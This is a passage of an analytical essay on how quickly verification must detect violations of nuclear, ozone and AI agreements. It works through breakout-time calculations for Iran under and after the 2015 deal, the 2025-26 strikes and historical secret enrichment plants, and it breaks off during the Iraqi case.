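# Detection delay and breakout time in nuclear, ozone and AI agreements

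## What makes detection timely

International agreements to restrain a dangerous activity, such as enriching uranium for bombs or making gases that destroy the ozone layer, depend on verification, meaning the inspections, satellite images, air samples and intelligence that each party uses to check that the others are complying. How soon verification would catch a violation matters as much as whether it would catch one, though debate tends to focus on the second question. A government that learns of a rival's secret bomb programme a week after the first test has detected the violation, but too late to stop the rival from building a bomb.

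Three intervals settle whether a discovery comes soon enough. *Detection delay* (D) runs from the start of a violation until another party has convincing evidence of it. *Response time* (R) runs from that evidence to action that stops or reverses the violation. *Breakout time* (B) is the time the violator needs, counted from the start of the violation, to reach the capability that the agreement exists to prevent. Detection is timely if

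D + R < B.

If breakout takes twelve months and a response takes six, evidence that arrives after four months leaves two months to spare, and evidence that arrives after seven comes a month too late. Inspectors can mostly influence only the detection delay. The response time depends on the governments behind the agreement, and the breakout time depends largely on the agreement's terms, which determine how close a party may lawfully come to the forbidden capability.

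### From danger signals to timely warning

The condition dates back to the first serious American plan for controlling nuclear weapons. In January 1946 the US Secretary of State appointed a committee under Dean Acheson, which recruited a board of consultants that included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and was chaired by David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, included among its criteria for an adequate plan "unambiguous and reliable danger signals" early enough for other nations to act, alone or together.

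The board concluded unanimously that inspection alone could not supply such signals while nations ran their own nuclear plants. Much of the work is the same whether the goal is power or a bomb, so inspectors would have to judge its purpose. A single uranium enrichment plant of the kind then in use would need an estimated 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as meters. Inspectors who did no research themselves would also fall behind the technology, and they could hardly search for a type of factory they had never heard of.

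The board's alternative was an international Atomic Development Authority that would own every uranium mine, enrichment plant and plutonium-producing reactor. Any national mine or plant would then be a violation in itself, and nobody would have to prove a motive. The board argued that it is far easier to discover an operation that should not exist than to catch the misuse of a lawful one.

That part of the plan shortens the detection delay, while other parts lengthen breakout time or prepare the response. Nations would run power reactors only on "denatured" fuel, which contains material that makes it unsuitable for explosives. A government that diverted this fuel might need two or three years to make a few weapons, though the board conceded that better methods might one day overcome the denaturing. The Authority would also spread its plants among nations. A government that seized the plants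 on its own soil would reveal its intentions, and its rivals would have similar plants to respond with.

Breakout time, B, is always an estimate, and the estimate can be too long. No government ever set up the Authority, but Acheson's committee did leave something like an early breakout estimate. It took five years as the time a well-equipped nation might need to arm itself, and doubted that any nation except Britain or Canada could manage such an intensive programme. The Soviet Union, which already had a programme under way and had help from espionage, tested its first bomb in August 1949, less than three and a half years after the committee's report.

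The board said much less about the "appropriate action" that the signals should trigger. Fred Iklé, a strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, addressed this in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé 1960). He argued that the risk of detection deters a violator only if the violator fears consequences that outweigh his gains. Iklé made the same argument in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1961, in an article titled "After Detection—What?"

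Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, reconstructs Iklé's gloomy answer. A violator might "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction". People around the world soon forget a violation, and the injured government may not want to risk its larger policies over an accomplished fact. Iklé thought economic and political sanctions were unlikely to work without military measures, which he divided into restorative and punitive. Restorative measures rebuild the military position that the injured party would have had without the agreement. With punitive measures, the injured party abandons restraint and arms itself beyond that position. He thought only punitive measures promised much deterrence, but they demanded a "double sacrifice" from the public, which would have to bear both higher defence spending and a greater risk of an arms race.

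So R can be very long, and sometimes the response never comes. One example of a long delay is the Krasnoyarsk radar, a case in the National Institute for Public Policy's *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*. American satellites spotted the radar in 1983, but the Soviet government did not concede until 1989 that it broke the 1972 treaty on missile defences.

Having to convince other governments with evidence adds further delay. In the "Yellow Rain" affair, the Reagan administration accused Moscow and its clients of waging chemical and biological warfare in Southeast Asia and Afghanistan. Many American allies were not persuaded, and Roberts traces some of the later distrust of American evidence to that episode. He adds that allies may find it more convenient to dispute the evidence than to join in punishing anyone. The detection delay in the inequality therefore lasts until the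 evidence convinces whoever must take part in the response, even if one government is already certain.

Albert Wohlstetter, who had worked on surprise attack at the RAND Corporation, worried that a country could do most of the work towards a bomb before violating anything. He made the case in "Spreading the Bomb without Quite Breaking the Rules" (*Foreign Policy*, winter 1976–77), reprinted in Wohlstetter and Wohlstetter's *Nuclear Heuristics* (2009). Michael Krepon's *Albert Wohlstetter on Proliferation* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009) called the essay prescient. The rules of the time allowed a country to openly stockpile plutonium or highly enriched uranium under inspection. Inspectors might notice missing material within days and still be too late. Timely warning, the standard associated with Wohlstetter, requires an alarm that leaves time to act before the material becomes a weapon. An agreement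 that permits stockpiles of nearly finished material fails that standard, however good its inspectors are.

*Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time* (Heinonen 2015), written during the negotiations with Iran, treats breakout time as the sum of detection time and "action time", the time needed to bring Iran back into compliance. Negotiators have to allow for both. Olli Heinonen, formerly the head of safeguards at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the world's nuclear inspectorate, estimated that if Iran cheated openly, the IAEA would notice within about two weeks and its board would need another week or two to take formal action. If Iran cheated secretly, the evidence would probably come from environmental samples, which take at least two months to analyse. A second round of samples and Iran's explanations would add at least another month. That would leave three or four months to act, which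 Heinonen considered extremely short. Disputes over what counts as a breach could take many more months.

### The odds of finding a violation in time

Nobody knows in advance how long a particular violation will stay hidden, so the inequality is more useful as a probability. Suppose that inspectors have the same chance of finding the violation in every month that it continues, and let D now stand for the average delay. The chance that the violation is still hidden after t months is then exp(−t/D). Because the response takes R months, the discovery has to fall within the first B − R months. The chance of that is

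P = 1 − exp(−(B − R)/D) when B is longer than R, and zero otherwise.

The table sets breakout time at twelve months.

| Mean detection delay | R = 3 months | R = 6 months | R = 11 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | over 99.9% | 99.8% | 63% |
| 3 months | 95% | 86% | 28% |
| 12 months | 53% | 39% | 8% |
| 60 months | 14% | 10% | 2% |

In the middle column, inspectors who take a month on average to detect a violation almost always succeed, and those who take five years fail nine times in ten. A 90% chance of success would require a mean delay of about 2.6 months. Quick reactions do little to make up for weak detection. At a mean delay of five years, even an instantaneous response would raise the chance only to 18%. If the response takes twelve months or more, every entry falls to zero, because the violator would finish even if inspectors found the violation on its first day. More inspectors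 and better satellites can't help then unless the response also becomes faster or the breakout time longer.

The constant rate is a simplification, and real cases depart from it in both directions. A growing programme becomes easier to find as it employs more people and buys more equipment. Laboratory work, however, imposes a minimum delay. If three months of sampling and clarification follow the first suspicion, as in Heinonen's concealed case, B − R shrinks by three months. With a twelve-month breakout, a six-month response and an average of three months to the first suspicion, this lowers the chance of success from 86% to 63%. Historical averages also probably underestimate D, because the record contains only the violations that somebody eventually found.

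The formula also quantifies Iklé's doubts about restorative measures. Suppose a violator gains G if cheating succeeds and loses C if it is discovered in time. A violator who compares the expected gain with the expected loss will cheat if (1 − P)G is greater than PC. If the injured parties only restore the old balance, C is zero, and cheating is worthwhile at any P short of certainty. Iklé described the cheater's bet as "heads you lose, tails we're even". If P is 99.8%, a penalty of one four-hundredth of the gain would be enough to deter cheating. If P is 10%, the penalty has to be about nine times the gain, which few governments could credibly threaten. *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections* (1989) uses the same two quantities, the probability of detection and the value of evasion to the evader.

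### Thresholds and running totals

This assumes that the harm begins at a threshold. A state with nine-tenths of the uranium for a bomb has no bomb, and it poses a different kind of danger once it gets the rest. The assumption is a simplification, since later weapons matter too, but governments treat the first weapon as the threshold, and B measures the time needed to reach it.

Ozone loss has no such threshold. Each tonne of CFC-11, a gas that manufacturers once used to make insulating foam, damages the ozone layer once it escapes into the air, whether it is the first illegal tonne or the fifty-thousandth. If illegal factories cause harm at a steady rate q, the total harm is q × (D + R), which does not depend on breakout time. At that rate, finding six years of cheating a year earlier would have prevented a sixth of the harm. Even late detection is useful because it can stop future production,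 but it cannot remove the gas already in the atmosphere, which lasts for decades.

A secretly trained or stolen model could do damage in proportion to how much it is used, or it could give its owner a lead that nobody else can undo. An AI agreement might have to deal with either kind of harm.

### What the agreements restrain, and who checks

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 forbids states without nuclear weapons from acquiring them. The IAEA checks their declared nuclear material through accounts, inspections and samples. The 2015 agreement with Iran added limits on enrichment itself to achieve a target breakout time of one year. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits the production and consumption of ozone-depleting gases, and has banned CFC-11 production worldwide since 2010. Governments report their own figures, and no international inspectors visit factories. Scientists provide the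 independent check by measuring the gases in the air.

AI has no counterpart. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes how an agreement might restrict training runs above a set amount of computation and data centres above a permitted size. It reviews ten ways of checking compliance, including satellite images, electricity use, whistleblowers, inspections and chips that report their own location. Its standard is "early and reliable warning signs", for which it cites the 1946 report, and "early" means before the violator has gained any meaningful advantage. It leaves enforcement to future work, so the proposals deal with D but hardly with R.

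The United States and China are still at the stage of talks on AI. In May 2026, after President Trump's visit to China, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Their Washington summit in September ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026), but it did produce a commitment to a dialogue on risks and benefits and to a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which match closely except that the American one uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI". The White House said the leaders had agreed on the American term (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

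US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants the United States and China each to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models. Two days before the countries' leaders met again, in Shenzhen on 19 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements had not settled who would staff the warning channel or what would follow an alert. The leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), but AI chips and export controls remained in dispute, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

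Bessent added the next day that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). By 28 November neither side had explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

As of early December 2026, neither government has accepted a limit on AI development that the other could verify. The incident channel might shorten the response to an accident that one side chose to report, but it would not help either government detect a hidden project.

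## Iran's declared enrichment: a year of breakout time and its loss

The 2015 nuclear deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), let Iran continue enriching uranium within limits meant to keep its breakout time at a year or more. Those limits are public, so anyone can use them to recalculate the one-year figure.

Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of the heavier uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235, and enrichment removes most of them. Plants turn the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and spin it in centrifuges, where the heavier molecules drift slightly towards the wall. One centrifuge separates very little, so operators link more than a hundred into a cascade and pass the gas from one to the next. At 3.67% uranium-235, a typical level for power-reactor fuel, 26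 of the 140 uranium-238 atoms remain. At 20% only four remain, and at 60% fewer than one. Weapons-grade uranium is about 90% uranium-235. Most of the work therefore comes early. Reaching 3.67% takes about 59% of the work needed for weapons grade, reaching 20% takes about 89%, and reaching 60% takes more than 97%.

### From centrifuges to months

Engineers measure this work in separative work units (SWU). They assign each kilogram of uranium a value that depends on x, its fraction of uranium-235:

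V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

The work needed is the value of everything that leaves the plant minus the value of everything that enters it:

SWU = P·V(p) + T·V(t) − F₁·V(f₁) − F₂·V(f₂)

P is the mass of the product, T the mass of the depleted waste, and F₁ and F₂ the masses of two kinds of feed. The lowercase letters are the fractions of uranium-235 in each.

The product in this case is one significant quantity, 25 kg of uranium-235, which makes 27.8 kg of uranium at 90%. The deal let Iran keep 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride at 3.67%. Fluorine accounts for about a third of that weight, which leaves 203 kg of uranium containing 7.4 kg of uranium-235, less than a third of what a bomb needs. The rest would have to come from natural uranium. If the waste still contains 0.3% uranium-235, Iran would need about 4,400 kg of natural uranium and would end up with about 4,575 kg of waste. Putting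 these into the formula gives

27.8 × 1.758 + 4,575 × 5.771 − 203 × 3.028 − 4,400 × 4.869 ≈ 4,400 SWU.

The deal allowed Iran to enrich with 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges, its oldest model. At about 0.9 SWU a year each, they would supply 4,554 SWU a year, so enriching enough uranium for a first bomb would take about 11.6 months.

The result depends on the assumptions. If Iran accepted waste at 0.4%, it would use a third more natural uranium and finish in 10.4 months. If each centrifuge produced only 0.8 SWU, the work would take 13.1 months. The deal also left 1,044 IR-1s at Fordow, an underground plant where it banned uranium enrichment. Enriching with those too would cut the time to 9.6 months. Breakdowns and rearranging the cascades would add time.

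The bomb's design matters more, since a design needing only 15 kg of uranium-235 would cut the time to six months. In *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020), the Arms Control Association acknowledged that nuclear-armed states have built warheads with less than a significant quantity. But it thought a country making its first bomb would probably need at least that much, because some of the metal is wasted in manufacture.

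Before the deal, Iran's breakout time was two to three months, according to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding the JCPOA*. In July 2015 Iran had more than 19,000 centrifuges installed, about 10,200 of them enriching uranium, and enough low-enriched uranium for several bombs. With that much feed, it could stop extracting uranium-235 once the waste was down to the level of natural uranium, and one bomb would then take only about 1,460 separative work units (SWU).

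The deal cut both the machines and the stock. Applying the formula to each combination shows how much each cut contributed.

| | Ample uranium at 3.67% | Only 300 kg of hexafluoride at 3.67% |
|---|---|---|
| 10,200 IR-1 centrifuges | 1.9 months | 5.8 months |
| 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges | 3.8 months | 11.6 months |

Halving the number of centrifuges doubled the breakout time, and limiting the uranium stock tripled it. Neither cut alone would have brought it to a year. The remaining provisions made both cuts hard to reverse. Iran had to dismantle its surplus cascades and store the centrifuges, pipes and pumps under seal. It also had to sell, ship out or dilute its surplus uranium. It could not make more IR-1s for ten years unless its stored spares ran low, and it could test more advanced models only in small numbers.

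### How soon inspectors would have noticed

The IAEA's ordinary safeguards include timeliness goals, which determine how often inspectors need to check different kinds of material. An older edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary sets the goal at one month for material that can be used directly in a weapon, such as highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium. The goal is three months if that kind of material has been irradiated in a reactor, like the plutonium in spent fuel, and one year for material that needs further enrichment or irradiation, such as natural or low-enriched uranium. The IAEA can accept longer intervals in countries where it has been able to rule out undeclared material and activities.

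The intervals roughly match the time a country would need to turn each material into bomb parts. According to the glossary passages quoted in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the IAEA estimates this time for the worst case, in which the secret workshops already exist, technicians have practised on substitute metals, and the non-nuclear parts are ready and tested.

A one-year detection goal for low-enriched uranium is too slow if a country has thousands of centrifuges and can turn that uranium into bomb material in two months. The JCPOA therefore added much closer monitoring. Inspectors could enter the enrichment sites daily. Instruments on the pipes tracked the enrichment level in real time, so the readings would change if a plant licensed to produce 3.67% started producing 20% or 90%. Seals on the stored centrifuges alerted the IAEA to any tampering. The deal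 also allowed inspectors to track uranium from the mine onwards for 25 years and monitor centrifuge production for 20.

Such monitoring would probably have detected a dash at a declared plant within days. Heinonen's more cautious estimate of about two weeks for open cheating still left more than eleven months of the one-year breakout time.

Critics focused on another interval, the 24 days that Iran could take before admitting inspectors to a suspicious undeclared site. They had wanted access "anytime, anywhere". Iran and the IAEA had 14 days to reach an agreement, a commission of the deal's parties then had seven to rule on the dispute, and Iran had three to comply. The Arms Control Association replied that Iran would never have accepted unlimited access to its military sites and that inspectors did not need it. The 24-day limit did not apply to declared plants, which inspectors could enter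 under the IAEA's Additional Protocol within 24 hours of a request, or within two hours if they were already on site. A delay of 24 days is tolerable when breakout takes a year, but it would have used up about a third of the earlier breakout time of two to three months.

### What the remaining months were for

The deal's dispute procedure could take up to 35 days. A party that was still dissatisfied could then notify the UN Security Council, and the old UN sanctions would return after another 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Neither Russia nor China could veto their return. With two weeks to notice a violation, the whole process would take about two and a half months. Before the deal, Iran could have produced enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb in that time. Under the deal, more than nine months would have remained for sanctions to hurt, for negotiation, and for governments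 to prepare and build support for a military attack.

The probability formula from the previous section gives a similar result. With an average detection delay of two weeks and a breakout time of two and a half months, a response would have had to work within about six weeks to have a 90% chance of stopping Iran in time. Only a military strike is likely to work that quickly. With a breakout time of twelve months, the response could take almost eleven months and have the same chance.

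### Disputes over the one-year benchmark

One complaint about the benchmark is that it measures the time to produce weapons-grade gas rather than the time to build a bomb. Iran would still have to convert the gas into metal, shape the core, assemble the explosives around it and fit the device to a missile. The Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* estimates that this would take several months or longer, and former American officials have said about a year. A leaked Israeli assessment from June 2020 estimated that Iran could have the uranium in six months but would need about two years for the bomb. A politician who describes breakout time as the time to a bomb therefore makes the danger sound much closer than it is.

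Negotiators still had a good reason to measure only the time Iran would need to enrich enough uranium for a bomb. Enrichment takes place in large plants that inspectors know, while a team could build the weapon in a small, undiscovered workshop. The Arms Control Association concedes that the later steps are easier to hide. Once the uranium leaves the plant, inspectors may not know where to look and air forces may not know what to hit. Iran had also started on some of the later steps. In 2011 the IAEA described Iranian work on a detonator, on turning highly enriched uranium into metal and on fitting a warhead to the Shahab missile. The shorter measure is the right one for planning a response, though it is a poor guide to when Iran would have a usable weapon.

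The Arms Control Association also considers it very unlikely that any government would break out to obtain a single bomb, since it would face sanctions and possibly an attack for the sake of one untested device. A government that wanted several bombs would need more uranium, which would give inspectors more time to notice. This argument was strong under the deal because the first bomb would have used up Iran's whole stock of enriched uranium. Each further bomb would have had to start from natural uranium and would have taken another 14 months, so three bombs would have taken more than three years. The argument depends entirely on the stock, and by 2025 it no longer held.

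Another weakness is that the benchmark describes the route Iran was least likely to choose. American intelligence agencies and the Arms Control Association thought that if Iran ever decided to build a bomb, it would more probably use secret plants than declared ones. This is partly to the deal's credit, since close monitoring made the declared plants unattractive. But a year of breakout time at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment site, would give no warning of a secret plant.

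Critics in Washington objected that the deal secured a breakout time of only twelve months, and for only about a decade. Total enrichment capacity had to stay level until year 13. In years 14 and 15 it could grow, which would shorten the breakout time. The Arms Control Association still expected the breakout time to stay above the two to three months it had been before the deal, because the limit on Iran's stock of enriched uranium would still apply. That limit would lapse after year 15.

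A year was almost certainly enough time for a military response. The record is less encouraging for sanctions, which the UN first imposed on Iran in 2006, nine years before the deal that ended them. Iklé's doubts also apply here, since a year helps only if governments are willing to act.

The Arms Control Association's broadest objection is that breakout time measures capacity, not intent. Estimates often assume the worst case, and a shorter breakout time does not mean that a government has decided to build a bomb. Events supported this for several years after 2018.

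### How the margin shrank

President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal on 8 May 2018 and reimposed sanctions. Iran kept to the limits for another year, and in January 2019 the US Director of National Intelligence still put its breakout time at about twelve months. From 8 May 2019 Iran abandoned its commitments in stages. By June 2020 it was enriching to 4.5% with more than 6,100 IR-1 centrifuges and several hundred advanced ones, and it held 1,088 kg of low-enriched uranium. The Arms Control Association put the breakout time at three to six months. The formula gives a result near the lower figure, a little over three months for 6,100 IR-1s with plenty of low-enriched feed.

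Iran told the IAEA about these steps in advance and inspectors confirmed them, so none had to be detected. Iranian officials said they would reverse all of the steps once the other parties provided the promised sanctions relief. The US State Department reported in 2020 that Iran was not engaged in key activities for developing a weapon.

Iran shortened its breakout time openly and in steps, whereas the condition for timely detection assumes that a violator rushes to build a bomb while others try to stop it in time. Each step cut the breakout time by a few weeks or months without itself producing a bomb, so other governments struggled to say which step should trigger the response that the year of breakout time was meant to allow. The detection delay was close to zero, but six years passed before anyone used force.

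Monitoring declined along with the breakout time. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) records that Iran stopped carrying out the deal altogether on 23 February 2021. Iran also stopped applying the Additional Protocol, and from then on inspectors could no longer check its centrifuge workshops. In June 2022 Iran removed all the surveillance and monitoring equipment the IAEA had installed under the deal, including the online enrichment monitors. The IAEA lost what it calls continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of what exists and where, for Iran's centrifuges and their main parts. It considers this loss permanent. Later inspections cannot establish how many centrifuges Iran made during the gap in monitoring.

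Inspectors kept their access to the declared enrichment plants. They visited Natanz's main plant on 27 May 2025, Fordow on 10 June and the Natanz pilot plant on 11 June. They would still have detected a breakout at those sites quickly, but by mid-2025 Iran would have needed very little time to complete one.

### The same calculation from 60%

Iran began enriching uranium to 60% in April 2021. The IAEA estimated that by 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg enriched to 60%, 184.1 kg enriched to up to 20%, and 6,024.4 kg enriched to up to 5%. These figures were reliable. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the 60% material, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), and had estimated only the remaining 8 kg, which is far too little for a bomb.

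Starting from 60%, Iran can again afford to be wasteful. Suppose it leaves the waste at 20%. One significant quantity then needs 48.6 kg of feed and leaves 20.8 kg of waste, and the formula gives

27.8 × 1.758 + 20.8 × 0.832 − 48.6 × 0.081 ≈ 62 SWU.

Under the deal, enriching enough uranium for the same bomb took about 4,400 separative work units. The 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges that would have needed almost a year to do this could now produce enough for one bomb in five days. In about six weeks, they could turn the whole stock into weapons-grade uranium for nine bombs. Extracting more uranium-235 from the waste would yield enough for a tenth bomb. *Trump Vowed to Thwart Iran's Nuclear Program. Here's Where That Stands* (Jakes, 2026) likewise reported enough for nine or ten bombs "within a few weeks of processing".

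In June 2025 Iran had more than 20,000 centrifuges installed, many of them much better than the IR-1. Real breakout times would be longer than the formula gives, because it does not include the time needed to rearrange cascades and fill them with gas. In July 2024 the US Secretary of State, Antony Blinken, put Iran's breakout time at one or two weeks.

The IAEA aims to verify highly enriched uranium once a month, which is too seldom for a breakout time this short. Iran could have made enough for a bomb between two visits. Even if inspectors had raised the alarm on the first day, governments would have had only a week or two to agree on the facts and stop Iran. The argument that no country would break out for just one bomb was also no longer persuasive, since Iran could have had material for several within weeks.

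Iran also needed few centrifuges to turn its 60% stock into a bomb's worth of weapons-grade uranium. The IR-6s at Fordow ran in cascades of about 174, less than 1% of the centrifuges Iran had installed. If each centrifuge did 5 SWU a year, a single cascade could make the material in about 26 days.

### The strikes and the missing uranium

On 9 June 2025 the IAEA (2025) told its board that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at three locations, and that it could not determine whether the material was still outside safeguards. Three days later the board found Iran in non-compliance. It also found that the IAEA could not verify that Iran had diverted no nuclear material, but it did not find that Iran had diverted any. On the same day Iran announced a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and the IAEA arranged to inspect it on 13 June. Israel began its attack that morning, and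 the inspection never took place.

The campaign lasted until 24 June and included American strikes on three sites on 22 June. It destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. On the first day of the campaign, Iran's foreign minister wrote to the IAEA that Iran would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and materials. The IAEA replied that Iran had to declare any transfer of material. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety by the end of the month, and on 2 July Iran suspended cooperation with it by law.

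Iran and the IAEA agreed on inspection procedures in Cairo in September 2025. By 11 November, inspectors had returned and carried out 11 inspections, all at sites that the bombs had not hit. They did not see the 60% enriched uranium, although the IAEA had reminded Iran in July that its monthly verification was overdue.

It was unclear from the start how long the strikes had set Iran back. A leaked assessment by the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency put the setback at a few months, as Croucher (2026) recounts in *Iran's real fortification at Pickaxe Mountain is doubt*. The defence secretary said years, the president said decades, and the Pentagon's spokesman said one to two years. Satellite images show bomb damage to buildings, but the breakout time depends on whether Iran still has the uranium and perhaps a few hundred working centrifuges, which the images don't show.

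A second, longer war began on 28 February 2026 and brought further strikes on nuclear sites (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*). Trump's main stated reason for the war was to prevent an Iranian bomb. In June the two governments signed a preliminary deal to end the conflict, and Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said that any Iranian pledge not to build a weapon would need "very strong" verification (Al-Monitor, *UN says Iran nuclear pledge needs 'very strong' verification*, 2026). By then the IAEA could provide no information on the "size, composition or whereabouts" of Iran's enriched uranium, according to a confidential report quoted by ABC News (*UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities*, 2026).

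The IAEA still did not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to its report of 13 November 2026, which Reuters described in *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the agency's only inspections in Iran in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. At the board meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said that no technical obstacle kept the inspectors out.

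Three days earlier Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, had ruled out inspections of the damaged sites until the war ends permanently and Iran's conditions are met. Mohammad Javad Larijani, a former senior official, had suggested that Iran might enrich to 90% for naval or other propulsion, though this was not a government decision. Stephen N R's *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb* found no verified evidence that Iran had used the gap in inspections to move towards a weapon. In October, Sky News Arabia's *غروسي* reported that Grossi had also seen no sign of Iran repairing or rebuilding the damaged sites. His observation is somewhat reassuring about the known plants, but it doesn't cover centrifuges that Iran may have moved elsewhere.

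### Acting before the evidence arrives

When detection is timely, a suspicious government can wait for proof and gains nothing by attacking early. Otherwise, it has to decide on suspicion alone.

Suppose a government puts the probability that Iran has started a dash at q, the harm from an Iranian bomb at L and the harm from a strike at S. If a strike would certainly work, it looks worthwhile when q × L is greater than S. A government that considers the bomb ten times as bad as the strike would attack once q exceeded 10%. If the strike has only an even chance of working, the threshold rises to 20%, which can still be reached without convincing evidence. Inspectors normally push q towards zero or one. Without them, q stays in between, and governments with different fears can reach opposite conclusions from the same facts.

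The Arms Control Association warned in 2020 that focusing on breakout time could help justify a strike, by creating the impression that a state must be stopped before it has its first significant quantity. It added that military action would only delay the programme and might persuade Iran that it needed a bomb for protection. Short breakout time was not the only reason for the attack of June 2025, and Israel might have attacked anyway. But its allies could have argued much more convincingly that there was time to inspect the new plant at Isfahan first if breakout time had still been a year instead of a week or two.

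The dispute over Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel complex near Natanz, shows the same pressure after inspections had ended. *What is Pickaxe Mountain, Iran's secretive facility* (Yeung, 2026) reports that Israel believes Iran has stored part of its enriched uranium and advanced centrifuges there. According to Croucher, both Israel and the United States believe that thousands of centrifuges went there after the 2025 strikes. No inspector has confirmed either claim. Trump said in July 2026 that American forces would probably hit the site "pretty soon", and in November he was still weighing an attack while Iran's uranium and inspectors' access remained sticking points in the diplomacy, according to Al-Monitor's *As Trump weighs Iran strikes, possible nuclear opening emerges* (2026).

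An attack on the mountain might not settle the question either, because if the tunnels collapsed, it would be hard to tell whether the uranium was underneath. Each round of bombing has left outsiders knowing less about Iran's uranium, and so with more reason to fear a short breakout time.

Iran has justified keeping inspectors out by calling routine inspections under continuing attack "materially impracticable", as Press TV's *Routine nuclear inspections 'impossible' amid aggression* (2026) reported. Gharibabadi also suggested that the requests for access might be meant to find out how well American weapons had worked. That claim is convenient for a government with something to hide, but the worry behind it is not absurd, because verifying where the uranium is also identifies a target for the next attack. To admit inspectors, Iran would have to believe that doing so made an attack less likely,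 and the attack of June 2025 began on the day inspectors were due at Isfahan.

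## Secret nuclear plants and the years before their discovery

Under the 2015 deal, inspectors would probably have noticed open cheating at Iran's declared plants within days or weeks, because they already had people and instruments there. They have no people or instruments at a plant they don't know about. Heinonen called sneak-out, in which a state reaches the forbidden capability through secret facilities, the most difficult violation to detect, but he didn't estimate how long detection would take. The best guide is the record of secret plants that were eventually discovered. Four cases have reasonably firm dates.

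| | Iraq's electromagnetic programme | Natanz (Iran) | Fordow (Iran) | Al Kibar (Syria) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work began | 1982 | 2001 | 2006, in tunnels possibly begun in 2002 | 2001 |
| Foreign intelligence knew | May–June 1991 | Suspicion from about late 2001 | "Several years" before 2009 | Suspicion from 2003, proof in spring 2007 |
| Inspectors knew | June 1991 | Mid-2002 | September 2009 | April 2008 |
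| Public knew | July 1991 | August 2002 | September 2009 | April 2008 |
| What gave it away | A defector, and magnets dug up in view of reconnaissance | Excavations and purchases | Excavations near missile defences | Photographs from inside the building |
| Distance from a bomb | 18–30 months from enough material | Years; about 100 centrifuges in place | No centrifuges in place; start planned for 2011 | Weeks to months from start-up, with no fuel loaded |

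### A secret programme on an inspected site

After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, the Iraqi government turned from plutonium to uranium enrichment. In 1982 its physicists began to explore electromagnetic isotope separation at Tuwaitha, a nuclear research centre near Baghdad. The method sends uranium ions through a strong magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter uranium-235 more tightly than that of uranium-238, so the two isotopes land in separate collectors. The United States had used the method in the Second World War but dropped it for a better process.

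IAEA inspectors visited Tuwaitha twice a year throughout. They saw only the areas that Iraq had declared, which took up little more than a quarter of the site, as Thorne recounts in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (1992). Davis and Kay, who both took part in the inspections after the Gulf War, defend the earlier inspectors in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (1992), noting that the rules of the time covered only declared nuclear material. The IAEA could demand a special inspection but had never done so, and no government had offered information that called for one in Iraq. In any case, IAEA policy was not to work with intelligence agencies.

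The agencies had little information. They assumed they would easily spot a plant that was so large and used so much electricity, and they doubted any government would revive a method from the 1940s, according to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*. During the war, American analysts thought Tarmiya, the main separation plant, might be a centrifuge or missile factory. A plane diverted from another mission hit its largest building with a few rockets, and hundreds of Iraqis then rushed to carry equipment out. This convinced the Americans that Tarmiya was important, and they destroyed it without knowing what it was.

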